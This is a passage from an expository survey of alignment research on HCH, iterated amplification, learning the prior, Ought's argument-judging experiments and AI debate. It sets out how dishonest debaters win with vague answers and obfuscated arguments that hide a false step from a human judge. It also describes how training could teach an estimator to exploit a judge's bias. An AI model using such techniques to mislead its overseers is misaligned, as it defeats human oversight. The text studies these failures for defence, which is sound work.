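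Under the definition, an error can therefore count as success if the observer doesn't recognise it. A reader asked Christiano how C might trick A[C], and suggested, among other examples, a plan that exploited a predictable flaw in A's reasoning, such as optimism about certain activities. Christiano replied that A[C] would know about the flaw, so if it went on reasoning that way, it would in some sense endorse doing so. Shah notes that a convincing but invalid argument also satisfies the definition, because an observer who finds it convincing will trust the system that offers it.

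Shah thought Christiano hoped to avoid this partly by limiting the messages each person could see and partly by having HCH check its own work. A version called filtered HCH looks for the best argument that a transcript is problematic, decides whether the argument succeeds, and repeats the check three times. A majority vote over these checks works better than in reliability amplification, because each check has only two possible answers, but it still wouldn't stop a fallacy that appeals to every copy of the person.

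Limiting what people see also removes knowledge they could use only with longer inputs, so a system built from such people would no longer be universal from the point of view of someone without those limits. Christiano suggested judging the system from an equally limited point of view, and a commenter asked why anyone should trust that judgment. Christiano replied that if a person learned he would expect good results from an AI if he knew little chemistry, he should be fairly reassured, although the AI might still cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen. He also agreed that the awkwardness came from a deficient definition. He thought a better one would probably have to define justified belief without reference to any observer, and that philosophers had studied similar problems at length but had not made enough progress for his purposes.

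### An argument in twenty steps

Deference is easy to describe in general, but an overseer faces a real choice when the system returns a conclusion he finds absurd. Imagine a valid argument in 20 steps for a conclusion to which he gives a 1% probability. A separate copy examines each step and gives it 99%. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

If all the steps hold, the conclusion is true, so its probability is at least 82%. The assumption of independence hardly matters, because each of the 20 steps has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the chance that any of them is wrong can't exceed 20%, however the errors are related.

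The overseer therefore can't keep all of his opinions. He can raise his confidence in the conclusion to at least 82% or doubt the steps more. To stay at 1%, he has to be at least 99% sure that the argument contains a mistake, which means doubting each step by about 5% on average instead of 1%.

Consistency alone doesn't determine whether the overseer should change his view of the conclusion or the copies' views of the steps. One approach is to treat these views as independent, then rule out the impossible case where every step holds but the conclusion is false. If s is the probability that all the steps hold, this multiplies the odds on the conclusion by 1/(1 − s).

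| Confidence in each step | All 20 steps hold | Odds multiplied by | Conclusion rises from 1% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 5.5 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 50 | 34% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 500 | 83% |

An overseer who reads the original argument and still gives its conclusion only a 5% probability isn't necessarily being stubborn. He had strong reasons to doubt the conclusion, and an argument with 20 steps could easily contain a mistake even if he is 99% confident in each one. More checking could change his mind if it raised his confidence in each step to 99.99%. Extra copies of him can provide that confidence when their mistakes are occasional slips, but not when they share a belief that makes a bad step look sound.

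A leaf who sees only step 12 doesn't know the argument's conclusion, so he can't fault a sound step just because he dislikes the conclusion, as he might well do if he read the whole argument. But he also lacks relevant evidence, since a good reason to disbelieve the conclusion is a good reason to suspect the steps. The root has that evidence and can still reject the conclusion.

A deeper tree doesn't remove this veto, because some copy must eventually combine the steps and write down the conclusion, and he will find it as absurd as the root does. He can send the steps out for another check, but if he warns the copies that one of the steps must be wrong, they may start to see faults in good ones. If he doesn't warn them, they will probably give him the same 99% again. Researchers who tested debate later met arguments whose flaw nobody could find, and his suspicion of the conclusion may be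 his only protection against such arguments.

### Whether HCH could match Ramanujan

Some people reach true conclusions without steps they can report. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations. A friend once gave him a puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The puzzle was to find the length of the street and the house for which the numbers to its left add up to the same total as those to its right. The answer is house 204 of 288, but Ramanujan gave a continued fraction that solved every version of the problem. When the friend asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he had known the answer was a continued fraction, and when he asked himself which one, the answer came to him.

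A reader of Christiano's work asked whether HCH could dominate an AI theorem prover that reasoned by intuition, as Ramanujan did. The reader agreed that explicit steps are enough to check such a prover's results, as mathematicians have since confirmed nearly all of Ramanujan's. But he saw no reason why splitting problems into explicit steps should reproduce the intuitions that led to those results.

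HCH might not need to reproduce the prover's grounds for a claim in order to change its mind. If mathematicians had checked 100 of the prover's claims and found 95 true, the copies could reasonably give the next claim about a 95% chance of being true, even if it struck them all as false. That would refute mirroring, but it wouldn't amount to domination, because the prover might also have good grounds for beliefs it never states, and its record on stated theorems wouldn't reveal them.

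One reply suggested that HCH would have to work out why the prover succeeded and then reason in the same way. The commenter found this plausible but questioned how much computation it would take. Christiano had assumed that HCH would need only a fixed multiple of a computation's budget to dominate it, such as ten million steps for a computation of a million. Understanding an opaque program could take far more, for example a trillion steps if the requirement grew with the square of the budget. It might also first require a good theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims.

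Another commenter proposed a rule for filtered HCH that would take less computation: treat any computation as problematic if HCH couldn't understand it within the fixed multiple. This makes sense for keeping out dangerous reasoning, but it would also discard true conclusions along with false ones whenever the method behind them was too opaque, leaving the overseer with what he already thought.

Doubts persisted about how much computation amplification needs. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022) observes that the only objection Christiano, Cotra and Xu raise to amplification is that it doesn't seem able to compete computationally with unaligned AI. An overseer with enough computing power might therefore learn what the opaque system knows, but anyone using that system directly would reach the same knowledge sooner.

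### Keeping the overseer's prior on purpose

In 2020 Christiano proposed learning the prior, a way for a person to update on far more data than they could read. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version developed with Christiano at OpenAI. Part of the motivation was that people can train a model only on questions whose answers they can judge. On other questions, the model may mirror people and keep giving the answer a human would give, even when it has the information to give a better one.

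Letting the model generalise in its own way has a different problem. Barnes imagines a classifier that learns dog breeds from labelled photos in which every husky is standing on snow. The rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits these photos perfectly, but so does "a photo with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky". A neural network may well learn the second rule and then misclassify huskies on grass. The method uses a person's judgment that the second rule is silly.

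It searches for a text z, which might be a set of instructions for recognising each breed. People say how plausible z is before they have seen any data, and how likely each photo's label would be if z were true. The best text, z\*, has the highest value of

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where x is a photo, y is its label, and the sum covers all the labelled photos. People then use z\* to label a sample of new photos, including huskies on grass, and a model learns to imitate them. Other models learn to predict the people's judgments during the search, so nobody has to make them all by hand. Each model trains on the same kind of example it will later handle, so the step from the old photos to the new ones comes from human judgment and not from the network's habits.

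A person considers one photo at a time and takes z as given, so no one has to study all the data. Similarly, a copy could assess one Monty Hall game without believing the axiom. The same z must account for every photo, so the search can't use a different ad hoc explanation for each label.

Enough photos can outweigh the prior's preference between the two rules. Suppose people consider the rule about wolves 10,000 times as plausible as the rule about white pixels. The wolf rule keeps that lead if both rules fit every photo equally well. But suppose the rules disagree on some photos, such as one of a poodle on snow, and the labels always follow the white pixels. If people give a label a probability of 0.9 when a rule predicts it and 0.1 when it doesn't, each of these photos favours the pixel rule by a factor of nine. Four of them favour it by a factor of 6,561, which isn't enough to overcome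 the prior. Five favour it by a factor of 59,049, which makes the pixel rule about six times as probable as the wolf rule.

Text z can also describe a range of possibilities instead of a single theory. Barnes shows that, with a suitable penalty for departing from the human prior, the best z is what a Bayesian would believe after updating correctly on all the data. The starting opinion then counts for less as evidence accumulates, which is close to the opposite of entrenchment. People still decide what is plausible at the outset and what each theory implies, so the method keeps the overseer's standards by design. If everyone misjudges what z predicts, more photos may only make the search favor the wrong text more strongly.

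Christiano recognised that the simple version would reach only a restricted kind of human-level forecast, because a person who reads a few pages of z may do worse than one who has spent years practising on the data. He therefore suggested using amplification or debate to assess a much larger z, perhaps a whole library, of which any one person would read only small parts. The amplified overseer would then supply both the prior and the judgments about what z implies, so any error that amplification failed to remove would enter the calculation twice.

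The main difficulty is writing z down. Barnes doubts that ordinary language can efficiently convey everything a vision model knows, and it is even less clear how written instructions could help a person understand protein folding. An alternative is to let z be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". But the notes might be wrong. If every husky in the data is on snow, a snow detector labelled "husky" works perfectly on that data. A person could catch the mistake by noticing that the "husky" detector takes no input from the parts that respond to ears, tail or fur, but only if they understood the network well enough.

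Christiano listed the difficulty of finding z\* as one of the two most important problems. Finding it may be harder than training a network on the labels directly, and teaching a model how a person would reason from it may be too. In later comments, he was less optimistic about using a smaller model to represent an enormous z. He had turned to the case where z is about as large as the competing network and the person has plenty of time to read it.

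## 2018 to 2021: experiments with people and small models

While Christiano was working out what amplified reasoning could achieve in principle, he and others tried parts of it, first with small models and puzzles and later with people who judged arguments. These experiments tested whether small steps can add up to a correct answer and whether someone who sees only some of the steps can tell when the answer is wrong.

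### Learning without an answer key

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five kinds of puzzle. One used a permutation, a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position. The model had to work out where an item would end up after the rule was applied many times. In another, it had to find the shortest route through a network of 64 points.

The program that stood in for the overseer knew how to split each puzzle. For 13 applications of the permutation, it used

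σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))).

The program asked the model where x would be after six applications, asked where that item would be after six more, and then looked up the last move. The model that learned to imitate the program needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to it, depending on the puzzle. A comparison model trained directly on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question but solved all five puzzles almost as quickly as the directly trained model.

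The model started with random answers, so the loop can replace wrong answers with right ones. In the route puzzle, the program looked for the first stop on a route, and it began by querying the model for that same stop. If it had only repeated the model's answer, a wrong answer could have lasted forever. But half the time it also picked a neighbouring point at random and kept whichever of the two was closer to the destination by the model's own estimates. A lucky pick could therefore replace an answer that the model had given in every earlier round.

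Mistakes also spread from easier questions to harder ones. The amplified team was always slightly less accurate on a question than the model was on the easier questions it depended on. The researchers limited this effect by making the puzzles larger only when the model matched at least 85% of its training answers.

These experiments don't show what would happen to a disputed belief. The program had no built-in answer for where x would end up, and the researchers had written it to split the question correctly. Whenever it looked up a single move, it got the true answer. It was like an overseer who always solves the Monty Hall problem by drawing up the table and never consults his intuition. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

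### Judging an argument in pieces

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organisation Ought put people in the overseer's place. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if they thought it was false, supporting it with subclaims and each subclaim with short quotes from the review. Another expert chose quotes that undermined the argument.

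The judges hadn't read the review, and each rated one step without seeing the other steps. One judge might estimate how likely a subclaim was given its quotes, while another estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people rated each step, and Ought counted a claim as accepted only if every step passed.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
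|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| The claim split into subclaims, with quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

With subclaims, the judges sorted 69% of the claims correctly, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. The size of this advantage depends on the pass marks, which Ought chose after seeing the ratings. A pass mark of 50%, which seems at least as natural, lowered accuracy to 59%. The results also don't show that subclaims helped more than quotes alone.

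In the table, the method's main fault is that it rejects true claims. The split arguments averaged 4.2 steps, so accepting 10 of 24 is consistent with each sound step passing 81% of the time, independently of the others. At that rate, a sound 30-step argument would pass about once in 500 attempts. An overseer who relied on such a method would keep most of his existing beliefs, because even good arguments against them would almost never pass if they were long.

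Ought also examined nine false claims that had passed under a looser standard. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the review stressed the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert who wrote the rebuttal could only quote from the review, so they could not show that the evidence was missing.

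Another claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The words "kids" and "brats" in the quotes made this look plausible. Anyone who read the whole review would have known that the activists were immature adults, but the evidence was too scattered to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. A judge could reason well about this step and still be wrong, because splitting the argument had hidden the facts he needed.

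### Debate between people

Ought's judges had to check every step, which is impossible for a very large argument. Debate was supposed to avoid the need for this. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that it was closely related to iterated amplification. According to Christiano and colleagues, the main difference is that in amplification an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, while in debate the answers come from an agent trained to defend one side.

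Suppose a claim rests on two subclaims, each of these rests on two more, and so on for 20 levels, so that the argument has about a million leaves. If the claim is false, an honest opponent can point to a false subclaim at each level until they reach a single leaf, and the judge has to check only that leaf. This works only if the opponent knows which subclaim is false at each level.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debated problems would be hard for them. Dishonest debaters soon began winning by giving vague answers and changing what their words meant halfway through. The researchers changed the rules to stop this. For example, they asked a teammate who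 had seen only the early part of the debate what the debater had meant.

Barnes and Christiano also had to stop the rules from training debaters to be overconfident. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever was closer to the truth, the exaggerator wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. Over 100 such claims, the exaggerator then loses over five times as much on the two false ones as they gain on the 98 true ones.

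The researchers found no rule that dealt with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that both debaters know are wrong even though neither can find the mistake.

### How an argument can hide its flaw

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a debater can defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A with an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, so they can't both be true. The mistake is in "A" if A is false, and in "if A, then F" if A is true. (Logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first part is false.) An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which assertion to attack.

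The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way. To support a claim P, they pick another uncertain statement B and assert "if B, then P" and "if the first assertion is true, then P". Both assertions are true if P is true, and exactly one is false if P is false. Each round doubles the number of assertions, so ten rounds produce 1,024. If the original claim is false, the argument is certainly wrong, but each assertion is 99.9% likely to be true because only one of them is false.

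The opponent may have an excellent reason to reject F and still be unable to find the mistake. In another of their examples, the debaters discuss RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors without finding them. A dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these statements must be false, but if the opponent could always tell which one, they could factor RSA-2048.

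Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause trouble in practice. A judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than running the test, and would then see that the opponent's failure to find a mistake meant little. They were more worried about the physics debates, where dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. A debater would choose a subclaim that was probably true if their answer was right and about 50% likely if it was wrong, then repeat the process. Unless they ended up defending something true, they would collect false but reasonable-sounding premises that made a false answer easy to defend.

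As far as the researchers could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics problem they had studied. The honest arguments were also long and complex. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. At the leaves, the two sides differed by at most a few percentage points, such as 100% against 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

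The examples Barnes and Christiano published are good evidence that skilled people can construct obfuscated arguments, but they don't show how often such arguments would succeed. Barnes and Christiano gave no figures for how often judges chose the wrong answer. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the mistakes, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

### What is left for the judge

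The judge's position is easy to calculate for the argument with 1,024 assertions. Suppose it is either entirely sound or contains exactly one mistake. The judge checks 100 assertions at random and finds nothing wrong. This was certain to happen if the argument is sound, but it was also 90% likely if the argument has a mistake. The odds that the argument is sound should therefore rise by a factor of only

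1 / (1 − 100/1024) ≈ 1.11.

A judge who initially gave the argument a 1% chance of being sound should now give it 1.1%, and one who started at 90% should now be at 91%. The judge who started at 1% would have to check 1,014 of the 1,024 assertions before the argument was more likely than not to be sound.

In the earlier argument with 20 steps, an overseer who was 99% sure of each step couldn't consistently reject the conclusion. He can reject it here, because his small doubts about the 1,024 assertions add up to 100%. He can accept each assertion as very probable and still be sure that the argument is wrong. The system then returns roughly what he believed at the start, although he has been neither stubborn nor careless. This mirroring happens with good arguments as well as bad ones.

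The judge's other option is to trust the debater. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more cases than they can prove step by step to a layperson. A physicist may reject an approach because similar approaches have turned out messy before. That experience is evidence, but the judge can't check it as a step in an argument. As with the intuitive theorem prover, the judge can rely on the expert's record only if somebody has checked that record. Ascription universality would require the overseer to take such knowledge into account, and the physics debates suggest that step-by-step argument often can't convey it.

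Iterated amplification has the same problem, according to a reply in the comments on *Debate update*. A question can be split into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer, and the resulting tree may be impossible to distinguish from a good one unless somebody unpacks all of it. An overseer in HCH who expects a certain answer may build such a tree by accident if he keeps choosing plausible-sounding subquestions that would support it, even though HCH has no dishonest debater to do so on purpose.

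One commenter doubted that most bad arguments work like this. In his view, people argue most about questions where their whole worldviews differ, and false beliefs come in sets. If an opponent exposes a contradiction, the person holding the beliefs will use another one in the set to explain it away. The two sides would then never agree on which steps are valid. If he is right, the physics debates were a fairly easy test, because everyone accepted the same physics.

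Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if somebody could find a mistake by searching at random. This is possible if the argument is small enough to search, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion could be false only if many of its steps were false. For example, if a wrong argument with 1,024 steps had to contain 100 mistakes, checking 100 steps at random would miss all of them only about once in 50,000 attempts.

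### Paying for estimates instead of flaws

Debaters can avoid the problem by writing out the whole argument in a form a human can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that this may take far too many steps even when the AI's computation is short. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues kept the splitting but changed the opponent's task.

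The prover, Alice, answers a question and splits the argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, estimates how likely each subclaim is and how the subclaims depend on one another, but he doesn't have to find a mistake. Alice then picks a subclaim to split next and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. In each round, she gains if Bob's estimate for a claim differs, in the direction she named, from what his estimates for its parts imply. In the last round, the protocol compares his estimate with human judgment instead. Alice loses if she names the wrong direction.

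Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that they can't all be true. Alice picks one, says that 90% is too low, and asks the judge to settle it. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, so an obfuscated argument no longer benefits her.

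Honest arguments have to meet a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call ρ-stability. If each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. About a quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If an argument instead needs every subclaim to be true, ρ is the number of subclaims.

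The main theorem covers arguments that Alice splits into subclaims over d levels. If she knows the answers to all her subclaims and the argument is stable, she can get an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob. If she answers only a fraction of questions correctly, some Bob can limit her average reward to that fraction of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small allowance. He needs only moderately more computation than she does, provided she makes few subclaims at a time. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, but the difference in reward can be small. With three levels, the guaranteed honest reward is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10, so a very large number of debates might be needed to detect the difference in training.

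The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it doesn't provide a way to train him. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to each verdict. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, and the definition of stability given here is part of the correction.

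The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even sound ones. Barnes objected that this leaves her original problem unsolved, because one could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part was recognising the good ones. She also said that the stability condition excluded any argument in which every step has to be right. This second objection applied to the earlier definition. The corrected one allows such arguments, but the protocol then saves little or no work compared with searching the whole tree. Irving agreed with her that the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions.

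*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains that stable arguments exist when a conclusion has enough independent evidence. It asks whether a human who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent. Answers from copies of one overseer often wouldn't be independent, because the copies share his errors.

The protocol also treats the human's judgment in the last round as the truth. Steiner asked what would happen if people had a systematic bias, such as always rating gloomy claims as improbable. Irving replied that this was a big issue and could make the scheme unsafe whatever the debaters did. If the last claim in a debate is that the two closed doors in the Monty Hall problem are equally likely to hide the car, and the judge agrees, Bob loses by giving the right probability, so training would teach him to predict the judge's mistake.

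### Whose beliefs were on record

An experiment can show that a judge changed their mind only if it records what the judge believed beforehand. The program in the 2018 experiment had no beliefs about the answers. Barnes and Christiano tested their judges' knowledge of physics, but they don't report what any judge thought about a problem before hearing the debate. The work on prover-estimator debate consists of proofs and involves no judges.

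Ought came closest, with 826 ratings of claims that judges saw without any evidence. The median rating was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when participants had to choose, they guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims. Ought didn't compare each person's opinion before and after they saw the argument. It also wanted judges without strong opinions, so that those opinions wouldn't influence their ratings, which meant the judges had almost no beliefs to overturn. To find out whether an argument split into pieces can change someone's mind, Ought would have needed claims that its judges were confidently wrong about.

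## 2020 to 2026: whether a tree of short consultations can learn

People who give up a firm belief about a difficult subject have often spent months or years studying it. In HCH, each copy of the overseer works for only an hour or a day, and the next question goes to a copy who remembers none of that work. HCH might therefore keep the overseer's old beliefs simply because nobody in it learns.

### A learner frozen at one moment

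In 2020 Demski compared HCH with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to claims, including unproved mathematical ones, and revises them over time. The probabilities act as prices in a market where simple programs bet on the claims, and programs that bet well gain influence. Roughly, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

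In the version Demski used, each trader is a strategy for answering questions and can consult the market before it bets. On any given day, the market therefore uses its own answers to help produce new ones, much as HCH does. It then gets feedback on some of the questions and shifts weight to the strategies that did well. HCH does not update in this way from one day to the next. Demski called it an amplified version of "a fixed person at a fixed moment in time", whose whole tree amounts to one "cognitive moment".

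Suppose the overseer can approach a probability puzzle by trusting his first impression or by listing the cases. His first impression gives the right answer a probability of 40%, and listing the cases gives it 80%. He starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of first impressions. If he reweights the two methods by Bayes' rule whenever he sees a solution, each puzzle doubles the odds on listing. He prefers listing after seven puzzles and gives it 91% of the weight after ten. In HCH, however, the copy who receives the thousandth puzzle still starts at 99 to 1.

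That copy could catch up if the solved puzzles came with the question. He could have other copies try both methods on each puzzle, then do the same calculation within a single consultation. So HCH can use feedback, but somebody has to supply it and the root has to think of using it, whereas a logical inductor uses it automatically.

A logical inductor also provably trusts its future opinions more than its present ones. Demski knew of no similar guarantee for HCH. HCH with the help of HCH is still HCH, so the definition has no later, wiser stage to trust. He hoped someone could show that each step towards HCH deserves trust, starting with the step from a person alone to a person with one level of helpers, but he didn't have a proof.

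He also didn't know how to turn a person into a logical inductor, which would take much more than the ability to ask that person questions. A commenter doubted that a trader could consult the market it belongs to, because limited computing power would require each consultation to be smaller than the last.

### Deliberation and trial and error

Christiano replied that HCH improves its predictions by deliberation, while logical inductors use trial and error. Trial and error works eventually, but it favours whatever scores well. Some of the successful strategies might have aims of their own, and they could do harm a limited number of times before the feedback reduced their influence. Christiano gave the drawback of deliberation as "who knows if it works", but it can stay closer to what the original person wants, and a person who is good enough at it may be able to keep such strategies out.

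Demski thought trial and error was hard to separate from deliberation. Weighing several hypotheses by Bayes' rule is a kind of trial and error, but anyone would want to do it while deliberating. He agreed that the algorithm works by trial and error, because it runs many programs without knowing which are useful. But it satisfies a condition for a series of changes of mind to be rational, and he regarded that condition as a theory of deliberation. He wondered whether HCH could have a similar guarantee if the overseer would eventually notice and correct any set of beliefs that let someone win money from him with certainty.

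Demski's answer shows that a tree can do some learning within one question, but not how a better method would carry over to the next. Iterated amplification does carry something over, because every round of distillation changes the model. But if the overseer keeps trusting his first impressions, each round will reinforce them.

### Observation, thought and practice

No amount of thought would correct some mistaken beliefs. Christiano said in 2018 that amplification was never going to produce empirical knowledge without contact with the world. He wanted it to work out a good way of handling data, and somebody would then supply the data.

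| Mistaken belief | What would correct it | Whether isolated copies could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching doors makes no difference | Listing the cases | Yes, if a copy thinks of listing them |
| The host opens a door at random | Records of past games | Only if the overseer remembers some |
| This scan shows no tumour | Skill gained from reading many scans | Only if written rules can replace the skill |

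The belief about the host is not evidence against HCH in particular, because a person who thought alone in a locked room for a thousand years couldn't find out how the host chooses either. Most of the disagreement is about beliefs like the one about the scan, where the copies have the relevant facts but must first get better at using them.

### Ten levels, ten questions and one day

In 2018 paulfchristiano guessed that ten levels of people, each with one day and ten questions, could get from no calculus to general relativity. If the root is the first level, the number of people is

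1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111.

Nine tenths of the people in the tree are leaves, and together they work for about three million years. cousin_it objected that a day isn't long enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked what the people at each level would do with their time, but paulfchristiano didn't reply.

Almost all of this work has to reach the root in writing. If he reads for four hours at 250 words a minute, a speed that would suit a novel, he can read 60,000 words, or 6,000 for each of his ten questions. Each of those answers has to convey what 111 million people found out. At 50 words a minute, which is more realistic for mathematics, he could read only 12,000 words in all, about the length of a textbook chapter.

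The pointers that paulfchristiano's guess allowed for would help. A copy could forward a long note without reading it, so the copies along the way wouldn't each have to absorb the knowledge in it. Many tasks also don't require fluency. Someone who has never studied calculus can apply a written rule to x² sin x, and another copy can check the result.

But fluency also helps people see which rule to try. Suppose a derivation takes 30 steps, with ten plausible options at each. A billion leaves could try every sequence of nine steps, but 30 steps allow 10³⁰ sequences. The tree would need a way to recognise a promising start, and people usually get better at that by working on many problems.

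Even perfect mathematicians would need evidence from physics to have good reason to believe general relativity. Einstein relied on what experiments had shown about light, and the theory gained support by explaining a small drift in Mercury's orbit. If the overseer remembers none of this and can't look it up, his copies might describe general relativity as one possible theory, but they would have little reason to believe it.

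### How long it takes to catch up

In another 2018 discussion, participants considered how much of each copy's time would go to learning what earlier copies had found. One compared the copies to alchemists who pass their discoveries on to pupils. He expected a limit of 30 minutes per copy to be a severe constraint, but thought a copy with about a week might catch up in a day or two and spend the rest making progress. Another participant could easily imagine a scientist who needs the whole week to catch up and is then replaced by someone who has to do the same.

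Both outcomes can occur in the same chain of copies. Suppose each copy has one day, and needs a tenth of a day to absorb every day's worth of earlier progress. If Kₙ is the progress on record, in days, then

Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ + (1 − Kₙ/10).

The first copies spend nearly all their time on new work. After ten copies, the record contains 6.5 days of progress, and as more copies follow it approaches a limit of ten days. If each copy has a week, the limit is 70 days. Kosoy's plan for copies to keep improving one another's notes has the same limit unless the notes also become quicker to learn from.

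Christiano wanted to avoid the limit by spreading the knowledge out. One copy might track one constraint on a theory and another copy a second, so no copy would need to absorb everything. The sceptic replied that people doing creative work draw on where they have looked before and what they thought of it, which often can't be compressed. Christiano asked for an example of scientific understanding that many short-lived people couldn't divide among themselves, and said that whether his approach worked was an open question.

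### Skills that exist only in practice

Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory and AI risk, had argued to Christiano that some abilities can't be shared in this way. A person may have learned a task through practice, with the method stored in their brain and usable only on the kind of input they practised on. For example, a radiologist might recognise a tumour in a whole scan without being able to say how.

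If a version of HCH limits copies to short messages, each copy of the radiologist might see only a small patch of the scan and be unable to use her skill. The tree might then miss a tumour that she would have noticed on her own. This is the reverse of mirroring, because consultation has lost a correct belief.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't recover such a skill except by redoing the training from scratch. But he thought a person who had never learned the skill might still be able to direct a tree that learned it. The copies could look for written rules that fit scans with known diagnoses, as in learning the prior. This might give the copies a skill the overseer never had, but only if somebody supplied the scans and the rules could be put into words.

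### One person thinking for a long time

Supporters of HCH often describe it as a substitute for giving one person much more time. In 2021 Shah discussed a business owner who can't draft a good contract. He suggested that the owner might do as well as an expert after a year of studying the relevant law, and that iterated amplification offered some hope of getting the same benefit with little effort. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that HCH adds people and doesn't give anyone more time. He asked where Shah and Ajeya Cotra had got the idea that the two were equivalent.

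Cotra answered with the example of choosing where to buy a house. With enough time, she could examine every neighbourhood in every city she was considering. If she had many clones, each could examine one feature of one neighbourhood. Others would combine these reports and compare neighbourhoods in pairs until only one neighbourhood was left. Given 200 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 20 features, this would take 120,000 judgments. If each judgment took an hour, one person working full time would need nearly 60 years.

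Wentworth concluded that the idea assumes problems can be split up, and Cotra agreed. Christiano said that HCH would resemble a person thinking for a long time if all went well, but that nobody knew whether it would. He said it isn't clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, and that HCH was an attempt to make that phrase concrete. Shah conceded that he had been speaking loosely, and said his argument required only that a large team of non-experts be as capable as an expert. Wentworth thought this made more sense.

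Shah's weaker claim leaves out part of how people change their minds. Someone who visits the neighbourhoods in turn may discover after a few weeks that noise matters more to them than the size of the garden, and start asking different questions. The clones all work from the list of features that Cotra wrote at the start. She could send them out again with a better list, but first someone would have to notice that the old one was wrong.

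### Evidence from human organisations

In 2022 Wentworth attacked HCH as an infinite bureaucracy, in what he admitted was a deliberately uncharitable rant. He rejected the argument that HCH would avoid the failures of real bureaucracies because all its members want to help. Most real bureaucrats are decent people who want to help too, he wrote, but coordination is hard and often fails anyway.

Wentworth's most direct evidence was an experiment by Ought, in which people solved programming puzzles in a relay. Each person had about five minutes to work on the puzzle and add notes to a shared document before passing it on. According to a participant who spoke to him, people spent most of their time catching up and kept repeating one another's work. Eventually someone would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in five minutes.

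Shah had predicted a similar result before anyone played. He expected one difficult puzzle to take more than 50 times as long in ten-minute turns as it would take one person working alone, but he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns. The relay is good evidence that catching up can use up a very short turn. It is weaker evidence about HCH, because the participants were different people working one after another, and they hadn't had time to develop a good way to divide the work.

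Wei Dai replied that Wentworth was relying too heavily on human institutions. Economists usually explain the inefficiency of these institutions by assuming that the people in them have different interests. Copies of one person have no reason to compete for credit, and they can add as many coordinators as they like. Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH himself, but wanted to know why shared goals and unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough.

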